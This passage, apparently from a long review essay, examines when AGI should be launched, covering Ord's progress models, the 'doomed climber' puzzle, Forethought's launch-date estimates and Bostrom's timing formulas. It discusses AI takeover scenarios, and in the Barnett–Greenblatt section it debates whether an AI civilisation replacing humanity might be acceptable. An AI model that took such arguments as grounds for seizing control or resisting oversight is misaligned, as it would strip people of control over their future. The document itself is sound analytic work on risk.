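If a successful future would instead last a fixed number of years, *L*, from the launch, the expected value is

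*q*₀ × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *q*₁ × *L*.

Delay now adds good years before the launch without removing any afterwards, so a later launch is better whenever *q*₀ is positive, regardless of *p* and *q*₁.

The table gives the value of the future in present-day years, assuming that *q*₁ is ten times *q*₀ and that *D* and *L* are both 1,000 years.

| When a successful future ends | Risk at launch | Launch now | Launch in 20 years |
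|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | 50% | 5,000 | 4,920 |
| On a fixed date | 95% | 500 | 510 |
| A fixed time after launch | 50% | 5,000 | 5,020 |
| A fixed time after launch | 95% | 500 | 520 |

If the date of humanity's end is fixed, people should hurry at a 50% risk and wait at a 95% risk, with the answer changing at 90%. If the end instead comes a fixed time after launch, they should wait at both risk levels. Premise 1 of the argument for speed is exactly true in all these cases, since waiting never makes the launch safer. An intractable risk is therefore not enough to show that AGI should come sooner.

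If the chance that the end date is fixed is *s*, an earlier launch is better when *s* × (1 − *p*) × *q*₁ is greater than *q*₀. At a 50% risk, *s* has to be above 20%. At a 95% risk, an earlier launch isn't better even if the end date is certain to be fixed.

The illustration so far leaves out the background hazard *h* from Binder's model, which puts the whole expected value of the launch at risk in each year of waiting. When a successful future has a fixed length, waiting is then better only if

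*q*₀ > *h* × (1 − *p*) × *q*₁ × *L*.

With the numbers in the table and a 50% risk, waiting is better only if *h* is below 0.02% a year. At the common benchmark of 0.1%, a year of waiting adds one present-day year but loses about five, so an earlier launch is better. Ord similarly says that an advance could be good even with an endogenous end if it lets people avoid the danger in the years they skip.

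The formula also applies to people alive today if their own death rate replaces *h*. If a successful launch would extend their remaining life from 40 years to 80, the formula gives the same 50% limit on a fixed risk as before.

Discounting also removes most of the difference between the two kinds of end, because a year lost in the distant future counts for almost nothing. A long future that starts at launch gives nearly the same answer as one with a fixed end date, and the test is again whether (1 − *p*) × *q*₁ is greater than *q*₀. Ord objects that the case for progress would then depend on impatience. People would reach the good years sooner by leaving fewer of them for those at the end, and this would count as a gain only because discounting gives later people so little weight.

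It isn't obvious whether a future with AGI would end at a fixed time or whether faster progress would bring the end nearer. If a successful AGI launch lets civilisation spread through space, galaxies will still move out of reach on a fixed schedule, which favours speed. Ord notes that Bostrom's 2003 essay was about this sort of case, in which humanity reaches its full size sooner but the stars still burn out at the same time. If the main danger after AGI is some later invention, an earlier launch would probably bring that invention forward too.

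### Objections to Ord

One reader of the essay objected to models in which progress jumps ahead instantly, because they leave out the value people gain during the change. Ord acknowledges in the chapter that progress would rise gradually but thinks this makes little difference to the result, and he seems to be right. Suppose people make eleven years' progress in ten. They live through every stage but spend slightly less time at each, and if humanity's end also comes a year sooner, they still lose a year overall.

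The same reader doubted that anything people do today could noticeably affect the world more than a few centuries from now. The benefits of most projects fade, and perhaps those of a burst of progress would too. Ord replied that he was imagining everything moving forward together. If the world of the year 1000 had existed in identical form in 999, we would expect the technology of 2025 to have arrived in 2024. The calendar date doesn't determine how well people will live in the year 3000, so he asked what would make the one-year lead disappear. The reader accepted the reasoning but thought the scenario too unlikely to guide real decisions.

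That doubt is reasonable for ordinary research or economic policy but less convincing for AGI. Anyone who thinks launching AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone already believes that one decision could affect the world for as long as humanity might otherwise have lasted. The reader avoided this conclusion by putting the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million.

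*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts Ord's framework but argues that people should choose the policy that is best if humanity's end is exogenous, which is faster progress. Its reason is that a civilisation that lasts until an external end has probably spread widely, governed itself well and had more time to improve, so its future would contain much more value than that of a civilisation that destroyed itself early. The article also gives an example in which slowing down would be better, where endogenous ends are 15 times as likely as exogenous ones but futures with exogenous ends are only ten times as valuable.

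But the comparison should be between a present year and a final one, not between the total values of the two futures, because in Ord's formulas a year's advance replaces a present year with a final one. If endogenous ends are 15 times as likely as exogenous ones, the chance of an exogenous end is one in 16, and faster progress is worthwhile if the final years would be more than 16 times as good as the present. Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress. He calculates that if the final years are ten times as good, a 10% chance of an exogenous end is enough.

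Other readers pointed out that nobody can speed up everything at once. Ord agrees that advancing some kinds of progress could make humanity's future longer or better, but says this supports advancing those kinds, not progress in general. If advancing everything would be harmful while advancing some parts would help, then advancing the other parts is probably worse than advancing everything. This matters for AI because a policy that brings AGI forward by a year doesn't also advance law, diplomacy or moral understanding by a year.

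Ord's result also assumes that the present is good. One reader thought that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the value of human lives, and that progress will eventually end that suffering. If so, *v*₀ is negative, and skipping a year is an improvement even if humanity's end comes sooner. Ord said this could well be correct, though it is very different from the usual case for progress.

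### The doomed climber

Ord assumes that a later end is better because it allows more good years. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) describe a case in which a later failure is worse. A rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before she falls. She may break a few bones if she falls without it, but she may die if she falls from higher up, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

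Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. For the authors, a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is expected to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

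It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The paper presents this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. It doesn't extend the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precise control while destruction doesn't. Using AI to improve safety might help it keep pace with the danger on average, but a brief lapse could still be disastrous, and a later lapse would involve a more powerful system.

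These are reasons to expect failure at some point, but they don't make it certain. In separate work, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine four "survival stories" about how humanity might avoid destruction by AI, two of which involve a plateau in AI development.

People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs. But they think mitigation would struggle against an extremely powerful AI, since undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that it might delay failures until AI is more dangerous. They concede that some measures could work like handles fixed to the rock, which would make the climber less likely to fall and also give her something to grab on the way down. She might then climb higher and still expect less harm, so premise 2 may not hold.

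Many proposed AI safety measures, such as a reliable way to shut a system down, might prevent some accidents and limit the harm from others.

The third group, whom the authors call holists, think it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. The authors agree that you should save the village, but they reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is inevitable, and that preventing small accidents might bring a larger one forward by making AI look safe and attracting investment.

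Holists also say that people might learn from a serious failure and prevent later ones. The paper replies that if safety measures make each climb worse, repeating the climb doesn't help. This reply is weak, because learning from one climb can change the next. In a footnote, the paper admits that it has no decisive argument against someone who thinks a serious first failure would persuade people to stop for good. It also discusses whether AI's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe, but considers this too speculative to rely on.

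### If failure is only probable

The paper allows for uncertainty about how powerful AI will be when it fails and how much damage it will do, but its main argument treats failure as certain. A safety measure might instead give AI some chance of never failing. For illustration, assume that an early accident would cause one unit of harm and a later catastrophe 100 units. The accident is certain without the measure, which prevents it but creates a chance *f* of the catastrophe.

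If only harm counts, the measure is worthwhile when 100 × *f* is less than one, which means *f* is below 1%. A measure that prevented nine in ten failures would still make things worse. Dropping the assumption of certainty therefore doesn't by itself defeat the argument, because a much worse failure can outweigh a large reduction in its probability.

Counting the benefits of success changes the result. If AI that never fails would bring 100 units of good, and an early accident would make people give AI up, the measure is worthwhile at any *f* below about 50%. Cappelen and colleagues reject the idea that a small chance of an excellent future justifies the risk, comparing success to hitting a shrinking bullseye surrounded by hazards. That is a reason to think *f* is high, but it doesn't rule out a benefit large enough to compensate.

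The illustration also works only if the early accident ends the climb. If developers repair the system and carry on, a catastrophe can still follow. Premise 3 has a similar weakness. A commenter on a forum page about the paper by Cappelen and colleagues observed that people seem to be rushing ahead even without promising alignment methods. If they will go just as far without those methods, withholding them doesn't protect anyone.

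There may also be a limit to how much harm a failure can do. Cappelen and colleagues note that above a certain height every fall is fatal, so climbing higher doesn't make a fall any worse. They think AI might have no such limit, since a system could torture people instead of killing them. But if the worst outcome is extinction, and AI is already powerful enough to cause it, a safety measure that delays failure gives people more time without making the failure worse. By Ord's reasoning, the measure is worthwhile as long as those extra years are good.

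None of this supports building AI faster. If failure is certain and more power makes it worse, then increasing AI's power before it fails does the same harm as giving the climber chalk. Another commenter complained that the paper overlooks the main proposal from people such as Yudkowsky, to halt development. A halt would keep the climber near the ground, so the argument against chalk doesn't apply to it. The paper does mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of its argument.

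## 2024–2026: how good the future after AGI would be, and for whom

Most of the models so far assign zero value to a failed launch, because nobody survives it, and a very large value to a successful one. Between 2024 and 2026, several writers questioned both assumptions. Misaligned AIs that replaced humanity might build a civilisation with some value, and AI that did exactly what its owners wanted might leave a few of them permanently in charge of everyone else.

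### Replacement instead of an empty universe

Bostrom's 2003 argument treats extinction as the loss of the whole future. Barnett objected in 2025 that this would be true if an asteroid killed all complex life on Earth, since nobody would be left to settle the galaxies. But AIs that killed or overpowered humanity could still settle them, with a huge population of their own. If those AIs had experiences or preferences, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their lives too, because utilitarianism gives no special weight to any species.

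Barnett thinks human extinction would be unacceptable because it would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. But he points out that ageing also kills each generation and leaves the world to people with different values. He also thinks people alive today have enough to gain from AGI that they should prefer faster development if the risk of extinction is below about 15%. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species as such.

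He accepts that a utilitarian could favour delay for other reasons, such as that AIs would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering, but he complains that people rarely defend these reasons. Since we know so little about the values of future AIs, he suspends judgement about whether their civilisation would be better or worse than ours.

Some people who replied saw nothing wrong with preferring humanity. Most people want humanity to continue, and AIs that don't exist yet have no preferences to weigh against theirs. Barnett answered that people save little for distant generations, so the preference must be weak. Their low saving is poor evidence of that, because hardly anyone expects their savings to affect whether humanity survives.

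Greenblatt doubts that partiality to humans explains most of the disagreement, because he thinks the same people would be much happier to see aliens inherit the universe than AIs. He thinks they are pessimistic about how AIs would behave, and that some of this pessimism is probably mistaken.

### Whether the AIs would feel anything

A value of zero could still be right if the AIs had no experiences. Soares thought there was about a 90% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would leave the universe largely without conscious experience.

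Barnett thinks consciousness is probably not so rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive worm more than 500 million years ago, so evolution may have produced consciousness more than once. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, something an AI could do too. He adds that an AI with a strange goal might still enjoy achieving it, as people enjoy owning expensive watches.

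An alignment researcher who debated this with him gave a reason why AIs might differ from animals. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain at the same time, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to make that possible. Developers usually train an AI with a separate procedure that adjusts it from outside, and the AI never receives the reward as something it could feel. The researcher gave perhaps a 20% chance that something like this is right. That probability is too low to justify treating AI lives as worthless, but the argument is a specific reason to expect less value from them.

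### Why human control might produce more value

Even if AIs are conscious, they might create much less value than people would. Greenblatt expects nearly all the value in a large future to come from deliberate efforts to create it, and very little to be a by-product of economic activity. The value of the future would then depend on how much of the universe's computing power goes to people or AIs with good aims, and on how good those aims are.

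He thinks a fairly small group of altruists could end up with most of the computing power. Suppose 10% of wealth belongs to people who have thought carefully about ethics and want to do as much good as possible, while everyone else competes for status. The status-seekers might spend their money on the best land on Earth or the prettiest stars, so the altruists could buy the rest of the universe cheaply.

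Some AIs might also be altruists, but they might disagree with us about what is good. Greenblatt says that if two minds both try to create good experiences, each may find the value of the other's results "easily 100x lower" than its own for the same amount of computing. He expects thoughtful people, after long reflection, to agree with one another more than with AIs, whose training may give them odd and complicated values. He describes his comments as quick notes, and the factor of 100 is a guess.

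The alignment researcher made a similar point with a toy model in which there are a million possible sets of values and living people hold a thousand of them, including yours. Your values would get a weight of one in a thousand in a future that gave equal weight to everyone's values, but one in a million on average under an AI with values drawn at random from the million.

Barnett replied that the next human generation will have different values too. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so our descendants may not keep it. He also expects AIs that learn from human writing to absorb many human moral ideas, and thinks they might be more utilitarian than people, most of whom aren't utilitarians. These are good objections to treating AI values as random. But our children share our biology and upbringing as well as our writing, so their values should still be closer to ours than an AI's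 would be.

A civilisation that waited could still decide later that AIs deserved to inherit the universe, whereas a takeover would probably be permanent. Barnett answers that waiting costs lives, and that humanity might not make the right choice. Greenblatt responds that if Barnett is right about AIs, people should carefully build a successor whose moral views nearly everyone finds reasonable, and give it most of the resources. That sounds much better than leaving the resources to whichever AI seized power. But the proposal doesn't help someone who thinks alignment is impossible, because then nobody could build such a successor.

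### What difference the value of failure makes

Suppose a successful launch is worth 100 and a failed one is worth *f*. If the catastrophe probability is *p*, launching is worth

(1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × *f*.

Lowering *p* by *D* adds *D* × (100 − *f*) to the launch's expected value. Waiting a year for that improvement reduces the expected value by a thousandth if the background hazard is 0.1%. In the table, *p* is assumed to be 20% and, as in Binder's model, the years before launch are given no value.

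| Value of a failed launch | Expected value of launching | Yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting | Fixed risk above which it is better never to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.08 points | None |
| 50, half as much as a success | 90 | 0.18 points | None |
| −100, as bad as a success is good | 60 | 0.03 points | 50% |
| −500, five times as bad | −20 | Waiting is better even without a fall | 17% |

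If a failed launch is worth half as much as a success, a delay must remove more than twice as much risk to be worthwhile as it would if failure were worth nothing. This weakens the case for waiting, but the case remains strong for anyone who thinks a year of safety work would remove even a fifth of a percentage point of risk.

Even a very small difference between success and failure can matter, because it would last as long as civilisation does. If a failed launch is worth 99% as much as a successful one, and the only loss from waiting is the galaxies that move out of reach, Ord's threshold for the yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting rises from one in five billion to about one in 50 million. With a background hazard of 0.1%, however, the threshold is about ten percentage points.

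Barnett's argument removes the reason to delay for the sake of alignment only if the AIs' future would be as good as ours on average. He allows for a future better than ours, which could raise the average to that level. If a failed launch were equally likely to be worth 0 or 200, its average value would be 100, the same as ours, and lowering the chance of failure would achieve nothing. But most published guesses are lower. Greenblatt's factor of 100, applied to the whole future, would make *f* about 1. In another forum discussion, one participant guessed that an AI-run future would have a ninth of the value of one run according to the participant's own values, and that a human-run future would have two thirds. That makes *f* about 17 and the yearly fall in risk needed about 0.1 points.

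The same participant thought misaligned AIs would probably be slightly worse than no civilisation from Earth, because they would occupy galaxies that aliens might have put to better use. If so, human extinction that left no AIs behind would be better for the universe than an AI takeover. This depends on how common aliens are and how good their values would be, both of which are unknown.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

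If a failed launch could be worth less than nothing, it may be wrong to launch even when the risk can't be reduced. Binder's rule, to launch at once at any fixed risk below 100%, applied when *f* was zero. If *f* is −100, people should never launch at a fixed risk above 50%, because the expected result is worse than not launching.

Nobody in these discussions offers a reliable estimate of how likely such an outcome is. The participant who gave the figure of one ninth thought the worst use of a given amount of computing might be five times as bad as the best use is good. However, he or she didn't expect misaligned AIs to have a reason to seek out the worst use. Another participant, who gives some weight to moral views that put suffering first, guessed that a universe under misaligned AI would have negative value on average.

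The last row of the table therefore describes an extreme case, in which every failed launch fills the universe with suffering. If only one failure in a hundred did so and the rest were worth nothing, *f* would average −5, which is close to the first row. Such rare disasters would dominate the calculation only if they were hundreds of times worse than a success is good, or if one gave suffering much more weight than happiness.

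A launch that kept humans in control could also lead to suffering. People already keep animals in factory farms, and they might treat conscious AI workers no better. One person who discussed Barnett's argument worried that fear and stress might be useful in intelligent workers, whoever was in charge. If so, a successful launch would be worth less than it seems, and it is hard to know whether success or failure would lead to more suffering.

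### Takeovers that leave people alive

For people alive today, the value of a failed launch also depends on whether a takeover would kill them. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at perhaps a fifth of the chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI, partly because even a misaligned AI might care slightly about what living people want. If only one takeover in five killed anyone, and people fared as well after the other four as after a successful launch, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of takeover by about four percentage points, instead of 0.8, to save more lives than were lost by waiting.

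Four points is an upper limit, since Greenblatt also thinks a violent takeover could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people without wiping out humanity. Survivors might also live badly. Someone who cares only about existing people still needs to know how many would die in a takeover, but on the impersonal view, permanently losing the universe to bad values can matter more than the deaths.

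### Success can go badly too

In the models, success means that the AI doesn't go wrong, regardless of who controls it. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, considers a person or small group using AI to seize control of the world. He argues that future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because people often fall far short of those standards and developers can choose what behaviour to reward.

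But an AI that takes over would be unusual. Davidson acknowledges that a takeover would suggest its alignment training had completely failed, and that an AI with very alien values might create nothing of value. A person who seizes the world is also likely to be worse than most. Davidson finds it plausible that the human takeover would be worse, but the comparison depends heavily on how people and AIs come to seize power. If he is right, alignment that makes AI obey its owners perfectly could prevent an AI takeover and still lead to a disastrous human one.

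*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People have some explicit control over these systems through voting and consumer choice, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people may lose their influence without a sudden takeover. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if developers had made AGI loyal to particular people or groups. Civilisation might then pursue growth for its own sake, even though nobody wanted this.

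Alignment research alone may not prevent either outcome, but laws against coups, checks on AI companies and ways for people to keep a share of income and political power might. These measures take time to develop, so waiting could make a successful launch more valuable even if it didn't make a failed one less likely.

### Forethought's estimates

In January 2026, Forethought tried to estimate how the value of a future without an AI takeover depends on when AI research becomes fully automated. It compared 2027, 2035 and 2045. To keep the calculation simple, it assumed that nearly all the value lies in a "near-best" future, and that reaching one requires four things:

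- No group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a war between great powers, ruins the future.
- Enough of the people with power have values that would lead them to something very good after careful reflection.
- They do reflect carefully, without fixing their values too early, and manage to bargain with people who want other things.

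Two researchers estimated each probability separately, given that the earlier conditions had been met. Each cell gives the first researcher's figure and then the second's.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
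| Successful reflection and bargaining | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

(The first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, but 2045 still comes out worst.)

Both researchers found 2035 the best year for AGI to arrive. If it arrived in 2027, AI might improve so fast that one company or government gained power over everyone else before institutions could respond. By 2035, governments would have had eight more years to get used to AI, and researchers would have learned more about philosophy, science and the design of institutions. Forethought also expects the final stage to be slower if AGI arrives later, which would give people more warning and more time to use AI to solve the problems it causes.

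The main reason for the decline after 2035 is that China becomes more likely to win the race. The second researcher put the chance that some country would gain an unbeatable lead at 90% in the 2027 scenario and 60% in the 2045 scenario, but the chance that the United States rather than China would win fell from 95% to 50%. The researcher thought extreme concentration of power was 50% likely if China won and 10–20% likely if the United States did. A Chinese victory therefore contributes about two percentage points to the risk of extreme concentration in 2027 and 15 in 2045, while an American victory contributes about 18 points in 2027 and five in 2045. These changes cancel out, so the second researcher gives the same 80.1% for both years.

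These numbers are very uncertain. The researchers called several of them "illegible guesses" and said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 best. They initially expected longer timelines to be better, but changed their minds mainly because of China. They also assumed that American institutions will remain much better than Chinese ones at preventing a dictatorship, which could change over 20 years.

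### Why waiting could help when alignment cannot

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20% whatever the launch date, and a takeover is worth nothing. By the first researcher's estimates, a launch in 2027 is worth 0.8 × 0.21, or about 0.17, and a launch in 2035 is worth 0.8 × 0.27, or about 0.22. A 2035 launch with this risk is therefore slightly better than a 2027 launch with no takeover risk, which would be worth 0.21. A launch in 2045 is worth no more than about 0.13.

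So a moderate delay can be the best option even when premise 1 is exactly true. The earlier "now or never" result also assumed that the value of success was fixed. If this value rises for a while and then falls, the best date may be between now and never. On the impersonal view, the galaxies lost in eight years are negligible compared with a gain of this size. But roughly 500 million people would die during those years, and for someone who cares only about existing people, a better distribution of power in the distant future might not make up for those deaths.

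A deliberate delay might not bring the benefits that Forethought expects from a later date. Forethought expects a slower final stage partly because AGI's late arrival would mean that AI had proved hard to improve. A government that postponed AGI wouldn't make AI any harder to improve, and cheaper chips could make the final stage faster. The delay would help only if people used the extra years to do things such as pass laws, prepare institutions and improve their understanding.

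The effects of a pause would also depend on who paused. If only the United States stopped, China would gain ground, which is what makes 2045 look bad in the estimates. A joint pause could keep the balance of power roughly as it is and leave time to negotiate how to share control of AGI. Either pause would prolong what Forethought thinks may be an unusually dangerous period, in which AI makes it easier to build biological weapons and great powers have reason to fight before one of them gains a decisive lead.

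Forethought gives another reason not to wait too long. Today's systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, which may make it easier to give them human values than to give them to AI that learned mainly by winning games. If a later kind of AI replaced today's systems, takeover might become more likely, and an AI that did take over might care less about what people value. Forethought still expects the risk of takeover to be lower if AGI comes later, partly because more people would be working on safety by then.

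## 2026: Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published in February 2026, Bostrom calculates when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, if what matters is how long and how well they live. Forethought's comparison of launch dates instead concerns the value of the distant future.

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view, which he used in 2003, for future work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, infinite ethics and whether we live in a simulation. He thinks these are important but harder to reason about, and says including them from the start would obscure some simpler points. He says that because the analysis leaves out so much, its results don't support any particular policy on their own, though critics expect people to use them to support one.

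### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argued that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient today. Without it, the risk of death on any one day is small, but the patient will probably die within months. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is equally true, since everyone now alive would then die of something else.

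A patient might also postpone the operation, hoping to find a better surgeon. Whether this is wise depends on how fast surgeons are improving, how fast the disease is progressing and how good life would be after a cure. Bostrom's models include a quantity for each.

The catastrophe probability in Bostrom's models is the chance that the launch kills everyone. Since a misaligned system might leave people alive, he thinks people alive today could accept a higher probability of misalignment than of catastrophe, possibly as high as 100%. That seems too generous because it ignores how badly the survivors might live.

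### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure from a world life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so people will live another 1,400 years on average.

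If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, launching gives an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 as long as

*p* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If quality of life also changes, the condition becomes

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life after launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%, and if it is ten times as good, to 99.7%.

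The limit is this high because 1,400 years is much longer than 40. If AGI added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure, people would have 60 years and the limit would be 33%. It would be 67% if all 60 years were also twice as good, and 93% if they were ten times as good.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infectious diseases. But the estimate assumes that ageing is curable and that everyone gets the cure. Someone who gives this only a 10% chance, and otherwise expects no change in lifespan, should expect 176 years on average from a successful launch. This lowers the limit to 77%, which is still very high.

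### When to launch

The next model allows people to wait while safety work reduces the risk. The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed share *g* of itself each year. In continuous time, it falls at the rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). (In Binder's model, *r* was the launch risk itself.) A person's expected years of life are then

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

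The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that the person lives to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, compare what a person gains and loses by waiting a little longer when the risk has reached *p*. Per year of waiting:

- The person gains one year of ordinary life.
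- The launch becomes safer, which adds *r* × *p* × 1,400 years.
- The person may die before the launch, which costs *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years.

Since 1,400 is 1/*m*₁, waiting is worthwhile as long as

1 + *r* × *p*/*m*₁ > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

People should therefore launch at once if *p*₀ is below the value on the right. If it is above that value, they should wait until the risk has fallen that far, which takes

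(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years.

This is Binder's rule with a personal death rate as the background hazard, except for the *m*₁ on top, which gives some value to the years before launch. That lowers the target only slightly, from Binder's 56% to 54% if the risk falls at 2% a year.

The table uses Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400. The last column uses the same formula but assumes that success adds only 20 years of life.

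| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch now if the risk is below | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% | Launch now if AGI adds only 20 years and the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | 33% |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | 32% |
| 1% | 69% | None | 24% |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1.2% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 0.4% |

The delays match the ones Bostrom published. The version of his table posted online for discussion has a mistake elsewhere. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table lists a delay of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4 years.

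The less waiting reduces the risk, the more risk people should accept today. In the top row, premise 1 of the argument for speed is exactly true, and people should launch immediately at any risk below 97%. If the risk instead falls each year by 10% of its current level, they should launch immediately only if it is already below 19%.

### Why slow and fast progress both favour an early launch

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. A person has a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year, and dying would forfeit a 50% chance of 1,400 more years, so waiting a year loses them about 17.5 expected years. If waiting cuts the risk by only 0.1%, from 50% to 49.95%, the safer launch gains them 0.7 expected years. Even with the extra year of ordinary life, they lose far more than they gain. If waiting cuts the risk by 10%, from 50% to 45%, they gain about 70 expected years, so it is much better to wait.

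If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting helps even more at first, but it soon stops being worthwhile. After 1.7 years, the risk is 1%. Removing that last percentage point would add about 14 years of life at most, while the chance of dying during another year of waiting would take away about 35. For a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8% a year.

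People should never launch if the risk is fixed above 97%. At 99%, launching gives them 14 years of life on average, compared with 40 if they don't launch. But even very slow progress changes this. If the risk falls each year by 0.1% of its current level, they should launch after 58 years, when it has dropped to 93%.

The best launch date for people alive today can come long before AI is safe. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching AI now gives them 700 years of life on average, and launching after 9.4 years gives about 910. The later launch would still have a 19% chance of killing everyone. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 2%, but expected life would drop to about 670 years, because more than half of today's people would have died before the launch.

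These results depend on a death rate that is too high for the near future. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but real death rates rise with age, and only about 0.8% of the world's people now die each year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, using 0.8% means an immediate launch is best only when the risk is below 6%, instead of 19%. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the limit is 40% instead of 69%. Real people should therefore be more willing to wait than the model implies, at least for a few years. But when the risk can't fall at all, the limit stays above 90%, so the correction hardly weakens the argument for speed.

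### Discounting and a better life

Bostrom next applies a discount rate, ρ, of 3% a year. It reflects only impatience, since the death rates already cover the chance of not living to see later years.

Discounting makes a very long life much less valuable. Forty expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth about 33. Success then makes a person's life less than twice as valuable, and the highest acceptable fixed risk drops from 97% to 44%. The timing formula hardly changes, and people should launch when the risk is below

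(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*).

If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay with discounting is 825 years. Nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then, so for them this amounts to never launching.

A better life after AGI works in the other direction. Let *A* be the discounted value of a life without AGI and *C* the value of one that begins with a successful launch. The limit for launching immediately is then

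(1 − *A*/*C*) × (*m*₀ + ρ)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*).

The table gives the limits that follow from these formulas.

| Assumptions | Risk never falls | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life no better | 97% | 69% | 19% | 3.4% |
| 3% discounting, life no better | 44% | 37% | 15% | 3.2% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% | 61% | 25% | 5.3% |
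| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 94% | 80% | 32% | 6.9% |

Making the future still better has less and less effect, because 1 − *A*/*C* can't exceed one however large *C* becomes. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should therefore never launch immediately at a risk above 34%, even for an infinitely good life. They can have the same life later with better odds, so they only have to weigh the fall in risk against the chance of dying first and their impatience.

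Discounting can also make an early launch more attractive. If life after AGI is ten times as good as life now, discounting raises the limit at 10% progress from 19% to 32%, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement. If life after AGI is no better than life now, discounting lowers the limit from 19% to 15%, because the extra centuries count for less.

This second effect doesn't apply if the risk is fixed. When *r* is zero, the limit is 1 − *A*/*C*, and discounting always lowers it. The limit falls from 99.7% to 94% if life becomes ten times as good, and from 97% to 44% if life gets no better. Discounting therefore weakens the argument for speed when waiting can't make AGI safer, though a large improvement in the quality of life offsets most of this effect.

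### When extra years are worth less

To allow for diminishing marginal utility, Bostrom gives a life worth *x* discounted QALYs a utility of

*x*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

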